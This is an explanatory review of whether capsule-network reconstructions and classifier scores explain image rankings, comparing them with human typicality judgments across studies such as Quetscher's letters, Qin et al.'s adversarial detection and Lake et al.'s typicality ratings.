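The 2022 training procedure is another reason for caution. After training the whole network together, Quetscher and colleagues trained only the decoder for another 20 passes through the data, using the capsules as fixed inputs. The pictures could improve during these passes while every class score stayed the same, so a picture's clarity depends on the decoder's training as well as on what the capsule contains.

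### Missing comparisons

Neither study asked people to rank the letters. Quetscher and colleagues say the network uses features comparable to those people use, and that images ambiguous to the network are also ambiguous to people. These claims are their own impressions from looking at examples. They could have tested the claims by asking readers to order a random set of Bs from best to worst without seeing the scores, then computing the rank correlation with the network's order.

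They also did not train an ordinary network on the same letters. Their case for capsules starts from published examples of ordinary networks relying on surprising parts of photographs. The capsule network only had to recognise letters, so its more sensible-looking results could be due to the simpler images, and an ordinary network might rank the same Bs just as well.

*Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks* (2020) compared a capsule network with an ordinary one, both over 99% accurate. Images made from the capsule network's features captured more of what members of a class look like than the minimal images from the ordinary network. This supports the choice of capsules, but the features were much harder to interpret when the capsule network had no decoder, so much of the benefit may have come from training it to redraw images. Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023), in *Towards the Characterization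 of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, examined several capsule networks on digits, faces and other photographs, and concluded that the representations may separate features less cleanly than researchers commonly state.

Quetscher acknowledged that her dataset was relatively simple, and an attempt to train her network on a more complex one failed. Readable pictures are much harder to get from photographs. In *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021), the pictures for CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, were unrecognisable except for horses. The suggested reason is that most photographs of horses show them from a similar angle.

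In photographs, background objects such as a sofa or a patch of grass often raise the class score. EMNIST letters have plain backgrounds, so a sensible ranking of them cannot show whether a network would ignore such objects.

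## Whether the decoded picture shows why an image scored high

Deleting the decoder from the trained letter network would leave every class score unchanged, because the decoder takes the class capsule as input and returns nothing to the classifier. Quetscher and colleagues trust the redrawn picture as an explanation because the picture and the score come from the same vector. But the picture explains the score only if it depends on whatever made the vector long.

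### Length and direction

Only the decoder uses a capsule's direction, so two images can rank equally and still produce different pictures. If a capsule had just two numbers, one for the letter's width and one for its slant, the decoder could draw a wide B from (0.9, 0) and a slanted B from (0, 0.9), two capsules of the same length.

A capsule's length also affects its picture, and masking is part of the reason low scores give faint pictures. Whether the capsule for B or the capsule for H shrinks to zero, the decoder receives the same 416 zeros, so the pictures of all 26 letters must approach one common picture as their capsules get shorter. The decoder was also trained mostly on long capsules, because training pushes the length of the true letter's capsule towards 0.9. Some correlation between score and picture quality would therefore appear even if every capsule represented its letter equally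 well.

A simple control would separate the two effects:

1. Take the capsule of the true letter for every test image and note its length.
2. Rescale each capsule to a length of 0.9 without changing its direction. For example, (0.18, 0.24) has a length of 0.3 and becomes (0.54, 0.72).
3. Decode the rescaled capsules and compute the structural similarity (SSIM) of each picture to its original image.
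4. Compute the rank correlation between these similarities and the original lengths.

If the correlation disappears, a reader learns nothing from the fading pictures in the ranking of Bs beyond the score printed underneath. If it remains, the longer capsules also have directions that describe their images better. This is quite possible, since a capsule is short when the votes for it disagree, and the sum of conflicting votes may not describe any actual B well. Neither letter study ran this control, and no other study of capsule networks appears to have done so.

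In the closest experiment, Tawalbeh and Oramas replaced single numbers in the class capsules of digits with values from across the range found in the data. They decoded the altered capsules and had the network classify the resulting pictures. Accuracy stayed relatively high for the original type of capsule network. But replacing one number changes the capsule's length as well as its direction. If a capsule has a length of 0.9 and one of its numbers goes from 0.1 to 0.5, its length becomes √(0.81 − 0.01 + 0.25), or about 1.02, which the squashing function cannot produce. Tawalbeh and Oramas also found that changing a single number often changed both the rotation and the thickness of a digit, so even the separate parts of the direction lack clear meanings.

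A network can also avoid this problem by keeping the class score separate from the vector it decodes. The network in *An Efficient Agreement Mechanism in CapsNets By Pairwise Product* (2020) has a separate activation for each class, which serves as the class score, and its decoder receives only a "pose vector" for properties such as rotation and scale. An image can then score low without having a short vector. However, the decoded picture is also weaker evidence of why an image scored high, because the score and the picture no longer come from the same numbers.

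Even if the link remained after the control, it would only show that high-scoring capsules contain better descriptions of their images. To test whether the decoded picture shows why an image scored high, researchers could erase strokes from the handwritten letters, comparing strokes that the decoder had redrawn with strokes of similar length that it had left out. If the picture does show why, erasing the redrawn strokes should lower the score more.

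### Exposing altered digits

The strongest support for the decoded pictures comes from research on adversarial images. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) altered images so that a network would give them a randomly chosen wrong label. They continued to use Frosst, Sabour and Hinton's method of flagging an image that differs too much from the picture decoded from the winning capsule.

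They compared three networks with the same number of parameters and almost the same accuracy on handwritten digits. The first was a capsule network. The second was an ordinary network with one group of units per class, as in the earlier work. The units in each group summed to the logit for its class, and the decoder received only the winning group. The third was also an ordinary network, but its decoder received the whole layer.

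Three of the four standard attacks changed each pixel by at most 30% of the brightness range. For these attacks, the share of altered digits that both got the wrong label and escaped detection rounded to 0% on every network. The fourth, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for small changes that produce the label the attacker wants, and its rate of undetected success differed between networks. Qin and colleagues also used an evasive attack, which changes the label while keeping the decoded picture close to the image.

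| Attacks on digits with a chosen wrong label | Capsule network | Ordinary network, grouped units | Ordinary network, ungrouped units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner: wrong label and undetected | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| Evasive attack: wrong label | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| Evasive attack: wrong label and undetected | 34% | 68% | 71% |

Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, most of the improvement came from grouping the units by class, which lowered the share of undetected attacks from 47% to 8%. The grouped network has no votes, routing or squashing, but it also computes its score and its picture from the same numbers. A network can therefore have the shared source that Quetscher and colleagues value without using capsules, and this shared source seems to provide much of the benefit.

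Capsules made more of a difference under the evasive attack, where grouping hardly helped. However, the capsule network did better mainly because fewer attacks changed its label. The share of successful attacks that escaped detection was 66% for the capsule network, 69% for the grouped network and 75% for the ungrouped one (the last row of the table divided by the row above it), so the capsule network's picture was only slightly better at exposing a successful attack. The capsules still have some merit, since the attacker evidently found it harder to change the winning class and keep a matching picture at the same time.

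The results were much weaker on other images. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, 26% of altered pictures of clothing and 90% of altered photographs of house numbers went undetected with capsules. The ordinary networks did about as badly on house numbers, at 93% and 94%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the distance between pixels measures visual similarity poorly for colour photographs. They also doubt that it makes sense to redraw a whole photograph from the capsule of one class if the photograph contains other objects.

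Detection works because a class can score highest even when the picture decoded from its capsule matches the image poorly. One standard attack made the capsule network give 86% of digits the chosen wrong label, and the detector flagged practically all of them. In each of these cases, small changes to the pixels had raised the wrong class's score above the others, but the picture from that class's capsule was still a poor match. The mismatch is a sign that something is wrong, but it does not show which changes raised the score. The picture therefore did not reveal what caused the winning score for these altered images, and the design does not guarantee that it always will for genuine ones.

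Qin and colleagues have a better argument for capsules, based on the images that escaped detection. When they used the evasive attack to turn house numbers into zeros, many of the altered images for the capsule network looked like zeros, which rarely happened with the ordinary networks. On clothing, the attack on the capsule network succeeded more often between similar classes. They conclude that capsule networks rely on features closer to those people use. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the images and observed the labels, but they judged the resemblance themselves from examples. The evidence also covers only the evasive attack. Mitterreiter and colleagues point out that other researchers found capsule networks as easy to fool as ordinary ones.

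### What the decoder cannot draw

A detail can be missing from a decoded picture because the classifier discarded it or because the decoder cannot draw it. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, developed ClaDec to tell these cases apart. They keep a trained classifier's weights fixed and train a decoder to redraw each image from the numbers in one of the classifier's layers. They also build a reference network with the same architecture, but train all of it to redraw images, not classify them. The user compares the original image with both pictures.

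For a handbag, neither picture showed the detailed texture, so its absence could not be attributed to the classifier. The reference picture showed the bag's grey tones, but the picture from the classifier had those of a more typical bag. Schneider and Vlachos concluded that the classifier relied on the bag's shape and not its grey tones.

This comparison would be valuable for the letters. Quetscher took the smoothness of the decoded letters as a sign that the network learns generalised shapes, but the decoder could produce the same effect on its own. If it minimises the average squared error over thousands of letters, leaving out a rare serif barely raises that error. If a capsule network trained only to redraw letters also left out the serifs, the smoothness would not be evidence about how the classifier recognises letters.

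The method is better at ruling reasons out than at confirming them. A detail that is absent from a whole layer cannot affect any later step, including the score, but a detail that is present may also have no effect. Ruling a reason out is still uncertain, because the classifier might store the grey tones in a form that this decoder fails to use.

Schneider and Vlachos tested their pictures by training new classifiers on them. They reasoned that if the pictures capture what matters for classification, a new classifier should learn more from them than from the reference pictures, which are closer to the originals. These are the accuracies for one of their two architectures:

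| Images | Last layer, ClaDec | Last layer, reference | Layer before, ClaDec | Layer before, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 90.5% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| 100 kinds of objects (CIFAR-100) | 31% | 37% | 41% | 37% |

The last layer corresponds most closely to the class capsules, and the classifier's pictures from that layer did worse than the reference pictures on clothing and objects. With the other architecture, the gap for objects was larger, at 39% for the classifier's pictures against 51% for the reference. Pictures from the layer before did better than the reference, at 60% against 53%. For photographs, decoding an earlier layer may therefore be more informative than decoding the one that directly determines the score.

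A poor explanation can also pass this test. A decoder could draw the same average handbag whenever the classifier's label is "handbag", and do the same for every other class. A new classifier trained on these pictures could match the original's accuracy, but the pictures wouldn't show why a particular photograph scored high. The new classifier's accuracy measures how much information about the class the pictures contain, so it bears on the second of the three claims in the argument from rankings.

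Decoding several layers can at least narrow down where an error arises. Schneider and Vlachos describe a handwritten 9 that the classifier labelled 7. In the picture decoded from the third-last layer, the digit still looked like a 9, but its loop was not quite closed. The gap was wider one layer later, and the picture from the last layer was a 7. Decoding the convolutional layers of the letter network might also help explain why a small line on a K counted in favour of C.

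### Whether capsules find parts

The decoded pictures would be more convincing as explanations of the scores if researchers could trace their strokes back through the network. If the picture of a B has a clear lower loop, for example, they should be able to find small capsules that detected a loop and voted for B because of it. Capsule networks were supposed to work like this, but tests have mostly found that they don't.

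Mitterreiter and colleagues tested 121 architectures on small colour photographs and on shifted, rotated and scaled digits. In their main example with digits, every capsule in the first capsule layer was active for almost every image. A capsule that represents a closed loop should be inactive when the image is an L. These capsules therefore do not seem to represent parts that some images have and others lack.

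They also measured how much the routing depended on the image. Each capsule in the two middle routing layers could send its vote to 16 capsules, but it switched between fewer than two of them. In the last routing layer, which leads to the class capsules, each capsule switched between about 3.8 of ten destinations. This layer is the most relevant to the letter network, which has only one routing step. The last layer's greater flexibility may come from the labels used in training, as Mitterreiter and colleagues suggest, and need not involve any knowledge of parts.

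In another experiment, Mitterreiter and colleagues found that rotating, scaling or shifting a digit changed the lengths of the capsules as well as their directions, and that the lengths changed more the further the digit was transformed. Capsules are intended to change only in direction when a digit is rotated. The finding is for the layers below the class capsules, so the class scores could be steadier, especially as training pushes them towards fixed targets. This would be easy to check for the letters by tilting each B a few degrees and ranking the images again.

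Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, generated images of characters made of known lines, so that they could separately test finding the lines in an image and recognising the character from its lines. When trained on the images alone, an ordinary network needed fewer examples than a capsule network to reach the same accuracy. They then trained another network to locate the lines and used the numbers from its last hidden layer as input in place of the images. With this input, the ordinary and capsule networks both learned from far fewer examples and performed about equally well.

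The capsule network therefore struggled mainly to get from the image to the parts. The letter network's decoder skips this step because it starts from the finished class capsule. The capsule network also had no clear advantage in combining parts into wholes, which routing was designed to do. However, Levi and van der Wilk measured how efficiently the networks learn, and a network that learns parts slowly might still use them after enough training.

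Tawalbeh and Oramas tested whether the small capsules in trained capsule networks represent parts of an object. They made heatmaps of the pixels that mattered for individual small capsules and for the class capsule, and measured how much of each small capsule's heatmap lay within the main region for the class. If the small capsules represent parts, the overlap should be high. On handwritten digits it was 31%, 12% or 3%, depending on how strictly they defined the main region. Combining the heatmaps of 200 small capsules did not increase the overlap. However, the heatmaps consisted of scattered points, and Tawalbeh and Oramas acknowledge that the measure favours smooth ones, so the low overlap is weaker evidence against parts than it looks.

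Tawalbeh and Oramas also switched off most of the network, typically keeping 35 filters in the first layer and the ten small capsules that seemed most relevant. Accuracy on digits fell from 99.1% to 95.1% with one way of selecting the capsules and to 78.5% with another. The decoded digits were incomplete but usually recognisable. Switching off a single capsule and recording how much the score and the picture each change could show whether both depend on the same small capsules, but they did not report this comparison. Their accuracies need some caution, because they reported that the reduced network improved from 84.3% to over 99% on small colour photographs, which is hard to believe of a network that has lost most of its units.

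### Putting the explanation on the path to the prediction

A network can also calculate its prediction from the explanation itself. *Proto-Caps* (Gallée et al., 2025) does this for scans of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Radiologists rated each nodule for malignancy and for eight visible attributes, such as roundness and the sharpness of its edge. The network has one capsule per attribute. It matches each capsule to the most similar stored example, called a prototype, and calculates the malignancy rating from the eight prototypes. Users see the training images that belong to these prototypes.

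The prototypes, unlike the decoded letters, are part of the calculation. If the network selected a different prototype for roundness, researchers could calculate exactly how the malignancy rating would change. But roundness may not be the reason for the change. Each capsule contains 16 numbers, far more than a roundness rating requires, so it could also carry information about the nodule's size or brightness.

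Gallée et al. tested in two ways whether the explanation and the prediction are related. First, they tried to predict whether the malignancy rating was correct from whether each attribute was correct. They succeeded in 94.1% of cases and describe this as a strong relationship. But the network's malignancy ratings were correct 93.1% of the time. If "correct" means the same thing in both figures, always guessing "correct" would have done almost as well, so the result is little evidence of a relationship.

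The second check is more informative because it measures whether the attribute and malignancy outputs rely on the same numbers within a capsule's vector, not just whether they share it. The network learns one set of weights for calculating an attribute from its capsule and another for calculating malignancy. Gallée et al. compared these weights and found an average correlation of 0.62, or 0.54 using ranks. This overlap is moderate, so malignancy also depends on aspects of the capsules that the attribute ratings do not use. A direct test would change a capsule in a way that alters only its attribute rating and measure the effect on malignancy.

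Gallée et al. also trained the network without any attribute labels, and its accuracy for malignancy was 92.4%, almost the same as with them. The network can evidently predict well without organising its capsules around the radiologists' concepts, so it is even more important to test whether the labelled version's predictions depend on those concepts.

In an earlier experiment, the same group had asked six radiologists to diagnose nodules with the network's help. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own criteria. The explanations improved their diagnoses when the network was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. Gallée et al. therefore recommend using the system mainly during development and testing, and in clinical practice only to warn a radiologist who may have missed a malignant nodule.

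## Class scores compared with human judgments of typicality

Quetscher and colleagues thought that letters ambiguous to their network were also ambiguous to people, but they never asked anyone which B was the best. Psychologists have collected such judgments since the 1970s, and other researchers have compared them with the scores of networks trained on photographs. This comparison is the most direct way to test whether people would call a network's order sensible.

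### Good and poor examples of a category

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a yellow banana a better example of a banana than a brown one. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others showed that people treat category membership as a matter of degree. This challenged the view, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, that an object either meets the conditions for belonging to a category or does not.

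Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, describes how typicality affects other judgments. People confirm that an item belongs to a category more quickly when the item is typical. If they learn that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans do, they readily assume the same of all birds, but they are less willing to generalise from penguins. Even strictly defined categories have more and less typical members. People rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than one with equal sides, and are more likely to think it isn't a "real" triangle.

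Theories differ on where these judgments come from. According to prototype theory, people form an average of the members they have seen and compare new items with it. According to exemplar theory, they compare new items with individual members they remember. For some categories, people seem to compare items with an ideal. The best examples of "things to take from one's home in case of a fire" are the most valuable and irreplaceable ones, not the average ones.

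### Lake's bananas and teapots

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, tested whether class scores reflect typicality. They chose eight household categories from ImageNet and found 16 photographs of each through Google. The photographs varied as widely as possible, but each showed a single large object from a standard view. None came from the ImageNet training set, because a network might give higher scores to photographs it was trained on.

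Thirty people in the United States rated how well each photograph fitted their idea or image of its category, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). The researchers averaged these ratings and compared them with the class scores of three networks, OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. All three had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes without any information about typicality. For each photograph, the researchers used the score for its own category, even if another class scored higher.

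They also tested a simpler baseline. It described each photograph by counting 1,000 kinds of small local pattern, and a linear classifier for each category computed a score from the counts. These are the rank correlations with the human ratings, using softmax probabilities for the networks except in the last row:

| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
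| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Average with logits | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | – |

To estimate the highest correlation a network could reach, Lake and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two random groups. The average ratings of the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.92. The combined predictions of all three networks reached 0.71, so the networks captured much, but not all, of the order that people agree on.

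The averages are more reliable than the results for single categories. With 16 photographs, a measured correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.25 to 0.88. The choice of photographs probably raised the correlations, because it is easier to agree on an order when the items differ a lot. If all 16 bananas had been yellow and unblemished, the raters and the networks would have had fewer differences to rank them by.

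Lake and colleagues tested both logits and softmax probabilities because people find an item less typical if it resembles a member of another category, and softmax lowers the score of such an image. The two matched human typicality judgments about equally well. However, they point out that logits may already reflect other categories, because the networks learned to tell classes apart.

The researchers then looked for typicality inside OverFeat and AlexNet. At each layer, they averaged the activity for 1,300 training photographs of a category to make a prototype, then measured how similar each new photograph's activity was to that prototype. The correlation between this similarity and human ratings rose steadily from layer to layer and reached an average of 0.67 at the top. The internal representation therefore contained the order that people agree on, and the researchers could recover it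 without using the class scores.

### What the networks suggested about human concepts

Lake and colleagues concluded that typicality can emerge as a by-product of learning to label images. Earlier laboratory studies gave reason to doubt this, because they had found that learning to sort items into two categories discourages people from forming prototypes. Lake and colleagues suggest that sorting into 1,000 categories may be different, because learning 1,000 prototypes could be easier than learning a separate rule for each of the 499,500 pairs of categories.

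The researchers concluded from the weak results for the baseline and the early layers that many examples and simple features are not enough. This is reasonable, but the baseline was also a less accurate classifier. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of a network's design and its accuracy, because no equally accurate system of a different kind existed at the time.

Lake and colleagues also found differences between the networks and people. People seemed to compare bananas with an ideal, yellow and free of spots, while OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as high as more ideal bananas. Since most real bananas are imperfect, they suggest that the ideal may come from the human mind rather than from visual experience. For pillows, people preferred rectangular bed pillows, but OverFeat scored decorative couch pillows higher, probably because ImageNet's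 training photographs contained few bed pillows.

### Later comparisons

Larger studies have found similar agreement. *What is the doggest dog?* (Filus and Domańska, 2025) found that the typicality orders of 42 networks trained on ImageNet were largely similar to one another and to people's. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019), 400 people judged over 100,000 images, choosing the one that was most or least representative of its class. Their choices correlated with every measure the study used to estimate how well a dataset represents an image.

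Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, tried to find out which theory of categories fits the human judgments best. They reanalysed an experiment in which about 30 people saw five images of the same category and chose the most and least typical. After removing sets in which an image did not clearly belong, they had 785 categories. They took the internal representations of five vision transformers and applied three theories to each:

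- **Prototype:** An image is typical if its representation is close to the category's average.
- **Exemplar:** An image is typical if its representation is close to those of many individual members.
- **Decision bound:** An image is typical if a weighted sum of its features strongly favours the category over others. The logits of an ordinary classifier work in this way.

The most typical image can differ between these theories. Suppose the only feature is how pointed an animal's ears are, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average is 6 for cats and 3 for dogs. The most typical cat has an ear pointedness of 6 according to the prototype theory, but 10 according to the decision-bound theory, because more pointed ears are always stronger evidence against "dog".

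The prototype theory did best when combined with the representation of a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It predicted both of a person's choices in 15.3% of cases. Random guessing would get both right in 5% of cases, because there are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst image out of five. The ceiling, based on how well other participants' choices predicted each person's, was 32.75%. The best model's improvement over guessing was therefore a little over a third of the gap between guessing and the ceiling.

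This qualifies the 2015 result because the decision-bound models were clearly the best at classifying images, but not necessarily at predicting typicality. A score that is good for labelling may therefore not be the best one for ranking. However, the prototype model's advantage was not consistently significant, and the experiment included only one set of five images per category.

Models that match people about equally well can still differ from each other. Inbar and Golan generated artificial judgments from each of their 15 models and tested how well all 15 predicted them. Only the model that had produced the judgments reached the ceiling, so the models made distinct predictions even though the human data could not always separate them. If agreement with people cannot identify which of 15 known models is right, it is unlikely to show how a particular classifier reached its scores.

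### Robins, penguins and white backgrounds

*How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) used a different design and found much less agreement. It compared language and vision models with people on 27 categories, such as birds and kitchen utensils. The study examined how typical a robin is of birds, for example, rather than how typical one photograph is of robins. The human data came from an experiment in which 250 people had 30 seconds per category to list as many members as they could. Members named by more people were counted as more typical.

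For the vision models, the researchers averaged the representations of several photographs of each member, then compared this average with the average for the whole category. For the language models, they did the same with the members' names. They tried both methods with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

| Model | Average rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, images | 0.14 |
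| Best vision model (ViT-Huge), images | 0.15 |
| CLIP, images | 0.26 |
| CLIP, text | 0.41 |
| Best language model (MiniLM), text | 0.43 |
| AlexNet and MiniLM combined | 0.50 |

The combined figure is somewhat inflated because Vemuri and colleagues fitted the weights of the two models to the same human data they used to measure agreement. They note that adding a second predictor can never make such a fit worse.

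AlexNet had reached 0.67 in 2015. The two studies measured different things, so the difference doesn't mean that the earlier result was wrong. ImageNet has classes for several species of bird but none for birds in general, so AlexNet had no general bird score that could rank a robin as more typical than a penguin. How often people name a bird also depends on how often they talk about it, which may favour language models. Vemuri and colleagues replaced most of the backgrounds with plain white, so the pictures no longer looked like the photographs the networks had learned from. They also removed the final layer, which computes the class scores, but this was probably not the main cause of the difference, because Lake and colleagues found the same correlation with and without that layer.

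The choice of photographs affects the result. In a pilot test, Vemuri and colleagues used a single random photograph of each kind of bird, and the correlation with human judgments ranged from −0.25 to 0.47 over 100 trials. Averaging several photographs gave a correlation of 0.24. The 2015 result therefore supports only the conclusion that class scores can put photographs of one familiar object in roughly the order people would choose, and does not show that networks share human concepts more generally.

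In *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations*, Durovic, Mur and colleagues (2026) briefly showed people photographs of five actions, such as cooking and biking, and asked whether a word matched the image. People confirmed a match faster when CLIP's representation of the image was closer to the average for that action. They were slower to reject a wrong word when the representation was close to the average for the action the word named. Like the prototype models, this supports a link between typicality and the internal representation, but the study did not use class scores.

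### The same order for different reasons

A classifier and people can rank images similarly for different reasons. OverFeat matched people better on bananas than on any other category, at 0.82, but Lake and colleagues suspected that people were judging bananas against an ideal that the network lacked. Two judges can produce similar rankings if one looks for unspotted yellow skin and the other for a smooth curved outline, as long as the best photographs have both.

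Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, examined this problem for judgments of realism rather than typicality. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that people had rated for how real they looked. They kept several networks pretrained on photographs fixed and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. Several of these models reached about 80% of the highest correlation that the noise in the ratings allowed.

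Two of the networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, predicted the ratings mainly by tracking image quality, which people had rated separately. Among the other successful models, retraining the same type of network usually gave similar heatmaps of the regions that affected its predictions. Heatmaps from different types of network generally matched only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well.

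Some of this disagreement could come from the imperfect methods used to make the heatmaps. The finding about image quality does not depend on heatmaps, and it is more worrying for image rankings. Sharp, well-lit photographs could receive both high typicality ratings and high class scores, even though sharpness is not part of what makes something a banana.

An experiment could separate such reasons by changing one property at a time. Researchers could recolour a banana in a photograph from yellow to green, or add brown spots, then measure how much the human rating and the class score each fall. If people's ratings dropped sharply while the score barely changed, the two would depend on different features, even though they had a correlation of 0.82 on the original photographs.

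### Unusual images and borderline images

An image can be a poor example of its class without resembling any other class. Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016) argue in *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* that atypical images and images near a class boundary are different but overlapping sets. A handwritten fragment that could be a b or an h is near a boundary, while a B covered in decorative loops is atypical but clearly not an h.

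The distinction matters because classifiers learn to separate classes. A softmax probability estimates how likely the class is given the image, while typicality is closer to how common such an image is within the class. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cat and dog photographs:

| Photograph | Share of cat photographs like it | Share of dog photographs like it | Probability of "cat" |
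|---|---|---|---|
| Hairless cat, seen from the front | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.99 |
| Curled-up furry animal, face hidden | 5% | 2.5% | 0.67 |

The probability of "cat" for an image is the share of cat photographs that look like it, divided by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of dog photographs. The hairless cat ranks above the ordinary but ambiguous cat because almost no dogs look like it, even though photographs like the ambiguous one are 50 times as common among cats. A ranking by softmax probability can therefore put unusual but unmistakable images above more typical ones.

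Networks often mislabel unusual images. Saleh and colleagues tested five networks on new photographs of typical objects and on photographs of abnormal-looking ones. AlexNet mislabelled 49.5% of the typical images and 75.0% of the atypical ones, while the newer VGG-16 mislabelled 44.0% and 77.8%. People could still recognise the atypical objects shown as examples in the paper, but a network gave each of them a wrong label with 100% confidence. An unusual image can therefore be far from the decision boundary on the wrong side, and would then rank near the top for a class it doesn't belong to.

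These results are compatible with those of Lake and colleagues, and Saleh and colleagues used class scores as one of their measures of typicality. If unusual images tend to score lower for their true class, the score will correlate with typicality overall. But a low score alone does not show whether an image is unusual, ambiguous or both.

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, treat typicality and confidence, meaning the highest softmax probability, as separate properties. They illustrate the four combinations with these images:

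| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | An ordinary golden retriever | A picture that could be labelled "hog" or "comic book" |
| **Atypical** | A toy hog | An origami hog |

One study measured typicality by how well the training images of the closest class represented a new image, based on activity in the network's last hidden layer. Among images with similar confidence, the network labelled the less typical ones less accurately and was more overconfident about them, so confidence did not capture everything about typicality. However, the study did not compare its measure with human ratings. A bed pillow could be atypical of the ImageNet training images even if most people would consider it a typical pillow.

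### Could simple images explain the order?

A ranking can also look sensible because the images at the top are simple. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found this in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* when they ranked images by estimated density, which measures how probable an image is under a model. Unlike a class score, density compares an image with all possible images, regardless of class.

Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by density using several types of network, most of which were designed to generate images. The photographs with the highest density tended to have smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas, while those with the lowest were busy and full of texture. As an independent measure of simplicity, they used the size of each photograph as a compressed JPEG file, which is smaller for a plain blue sky than for thick foliage. The rank correlation between density and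 this measure of simplicity was 0.58 for one network and between 0.73 and 0.90 for three others.

The order depended surprisingly little on the training images. Lu and colleagues retrained three networks on only the 10% of images with the lowest density, and then on just the single lowest-density image. They also tested the networks before any training. The table gives the rank correlation with the order from the fully trained version, with two values where they tested two stages of training:

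| Network | Untrained | Trained on one complex image | Trained on the most complex 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.80, 0.94 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| Glow | 0.48 | 0.89, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |

After training on one complicated image, iGPT and Glow still ranked thousands of unseen photographs from simple to complex. PixelCNN++ did not, possibly because it had learned the colours and textures of that one image too closely. Glow partly produced this order before training, so its architecture alone must favour some simple images. In the other two networks, the order appeared only with training.

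DINOv2 was an exception on CIFAR-10, where its order was almost unrelated to those of most other networks. Lu and colleagues attribute this to enlarging the tiny photographs to fit a network built for bigger ones. On ImageNet photographs, the orders from DINOv2 and two other networks correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.57 and with JPEG simplicity at 0.51 to 0.66.

The closest case to an image ranking is the set of eagles among the ImageNet photographs. The networks ranked these by density, with clean pictures first and cluttered ones last. Density doesn't involve a score for "eagle", but someone looking at the list could easily conclude that the networks represent what a good eagle looks like.

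Simple pictures could also get higher class scores. A picture of a banana on a plain table contains little evidence for other classes, whereas one taken in a crowded kitchen may include bowls, bottles and microwaves. People may rate the plain picture as a better example because the banana is easier to see. Part of the agreement between the two rankings would then come from both placing clear pictures higher, not from a similarity between the network's representation of bananas and the raters' idea of a good one.

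Lake and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing photographs of single, large, unobstructed objects, but these can still differ in texture and background. They tested only trained networks and did not compare their rankings with any measure of simplicity. A partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two orders agree once a third is taken into account, would provide such a check:

r = (r_SH − r_SC r_HC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_HC²))

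Here r_SH is the correlation between class scores and human ratings, while r_SC and r_HC are their correlations with simplicity. If r_SH is 0.67 and simplicity correlates at 0.5 with both, the partial correlation is still 0.56. Simplicity would have to correlate at about 0.82 with both to reduce the partial correlation to zero. That seems unlikely for Lake's carefully chosen photographs, but simplicity could matter more in an ordinary collection, where some pictures show a single object and others a crowded room.

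## Two horse classifiers that ranked well for different reasons

Sharp pictures and simple backgrounds are only possible reasons for a sensible ranking of bananas, but in one well-known case researchers found the actual reason for a good ranking. Two classifiers ranked photographs of horses about equally well, with nearly the same average precision, the usual measure of ranking quality. One relied mainly on the horses, while the other relied heavily on a small copyright notice in the corner of some photographs.

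### Average precision

Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images for one class. To compute it for "horse", we sort all photographs by their horse score, from highest to lowest. At each photograph of a horse, we calculate the precision, which is the share of horse photographs among those ranked at or above it. The average precision is the mean of these values.

| Place | Photograph | Precision at each horse |
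|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horse | 1/1 = 1 |
| 2 | Horse | 2/2 = 1 |
| 3 | Dog | |
| 4 | Horse | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | Car | |
| 6 | Boat | |

This ranking has an average precision of (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92. It would be 1 if all three horses were at the top and (1/4 + 2/5 + 3/6)/3 = 0.38 if they were at the bottom.

The measure is useful for rare classes. If only 5 of 100 photographs show a horse, a program that labels every photograph "no horse" is right 95% of the time, but it doesn't rank the horse photographs above the others.

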